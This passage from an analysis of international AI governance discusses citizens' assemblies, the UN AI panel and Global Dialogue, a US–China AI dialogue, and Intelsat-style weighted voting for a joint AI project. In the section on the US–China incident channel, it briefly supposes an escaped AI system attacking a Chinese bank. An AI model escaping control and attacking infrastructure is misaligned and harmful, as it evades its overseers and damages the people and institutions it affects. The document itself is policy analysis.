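Even the best-established citizens' assemblies depend on politicians. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and the Brussels parliament regularly brings together 45 citizens and 15 of its own members. According to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026), such assemblies rely on political institutions for money and legitimacy, and elected politicians decide whether to adopt their proposals. A global assembly would have no parliament to respond to its proposals, or electorate to vote out a government that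 ignored them.

Landemore and Tang have a fairly good answer to this. If the race is a stag hunt, states already want to slow down together, so the assembly needs credibility but not the power to compel them. That answer fails if a government thinks the danger is small or expects to win safely, because it would then race even if it knew its rival had paused. Trump, who calls the warnings exaggerated, may well be in that position. An assembly might still change voters' views of the danger, but this would take longer than reassuring governments that were already worried.

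### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the citizens' track

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, but they may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States one of two countries voting against.

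The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to take place in New York in 2027. Its chairs publish a non-binding summary. Nearly every country can speak there, including many without a frontier developer. However, governments can speak for their people at the UN without consulting them, and some governments were never elected.

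Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched around the time of the Geneva meeting, aims to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America. The non-profit Connected by Data is its temporary secretariat. In late July the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

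Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several forms a citizens' track could take, including a network of local dialogues that feed one global report, online platforms that collect views on a large scale, and an expert body with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies. For example, the expert body could pay a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment. This last option looks cheapest and quickest because the assemblies already have members. All three would give citizens input into a meeting that has no power over developers, so citizens would have even less control than the governments attending it.

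### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China could do much more by themselves. The Korea Times puts China's share of AI computing capacity at 15%, which brings the two countries' combined share to about 90%. An agreement between them would therefore cover most frontier training, but the two governments would represent only about a fifth of the world's people, and most of those people live in China, which does not have free elections.

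*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that both governments announced a dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". They commit both sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits and setting up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither mentions a limit on training or a slower pace.

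In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences over AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, however, that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would widen a November 2024 understanding that AI should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten promise is hard to verify, and each side may later remember it differently. Trump has also said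 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The incident channel could be the most useful part. If an escaped AI system attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in and to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The channel would work much better if American law required developers to report such incidents at once.

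| Body | Who is represented | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts, acting for themselves | The content of its own reports |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | Governments, with other groups taking part | Nothing binding |
| **Citizens' track** | Campaign groups now, and citizens if it succeeds | Nothing yet |
| **US–China dialogue** | Two governments | Whatever both presidents accept |
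| **2021 Global Assembly** | 100 people chosen by lottery | The text of its declaration |

### A jointly governed AI project

Governments could also build advanced AI together. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, and its members shared the costs and control. Like frontier AI, satellites were expensive, had military uses and depended on technology in which the United States was well ahead.

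Intelsat allocated votes by investment. At first the United States had 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% between them. An important decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% in all. Important decisions therefore required the support of the United States and at least some Europeans.

The allies disliked American dominance, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced it. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, whatever their share. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision without the support of at least three other board members.

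An AI project with weighted votes would give most of the world very little power. The table shows what would happen if every country joined, votes were based on The Korea Times's estimates of computing capacity, and the 1964 rule applied.

| | Share of votes | Share of world population | Could block a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 75% | 4% | Yes |
| **China** | 15% | 17% | Yes |
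| **European Union** | 5% | 5% | No |
| **Everyone else** | 5% | About 74% | No |

A decision would need 87.5% of the votes. The European Union and all the smaller countries, voting together, could not stop a training run that the United States and China both wanted. They could stop it under the 1973 rules, because the American share would be capped and the number of countries would count as well as their investment.

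Neither set of rules was democratic in the sense used here. Most members of Intelsat's board represented national telephone authorities, and the American member was a private company, Comsat. A French voter who disagreed with a decision could only vote for a different French government and hope that it gave its representative new instructions. Intelsat also had an assembly in which every government had one vote, but the board made most of the practical decisions. Giving each state one vote also gives people unequal votes, since a country of 100,000 people would count as much as India.

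A multinational AI project could come closer to democratic control if its members' parliaments had to approve each step past a danger threshold and representatives had to publish their votes. A citizens' assembly from the member countries could set the threshold. These measures would still leave out people in countries that did not join, and parliaments in authoritarian member countries would approve whatever their governments told them to.

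The effect on safety would depend mostly on who joined. If one project replaced several competing companies, its members would have less reason to cut precautions, and a leader who wanted to misuse the technology would need other governments to agree. The Soviet Union, however, stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but an AI project open only to America's allies would still be racing China, possibly with more money and computing power than any of its members had before.

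The United States seems to have little reason to share control now, since it has three-quarters of the world's computing capacity and a president who rejects international regulation. It might do so if it needed something from its allies, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their resources without waiting for the United States and China. Together they have about a tenth of the world's capacity, so they would probably struggle to build a rival frontier model, but they could afford a joint laboratory to test American and Chinese models before allowing those models into their markets.
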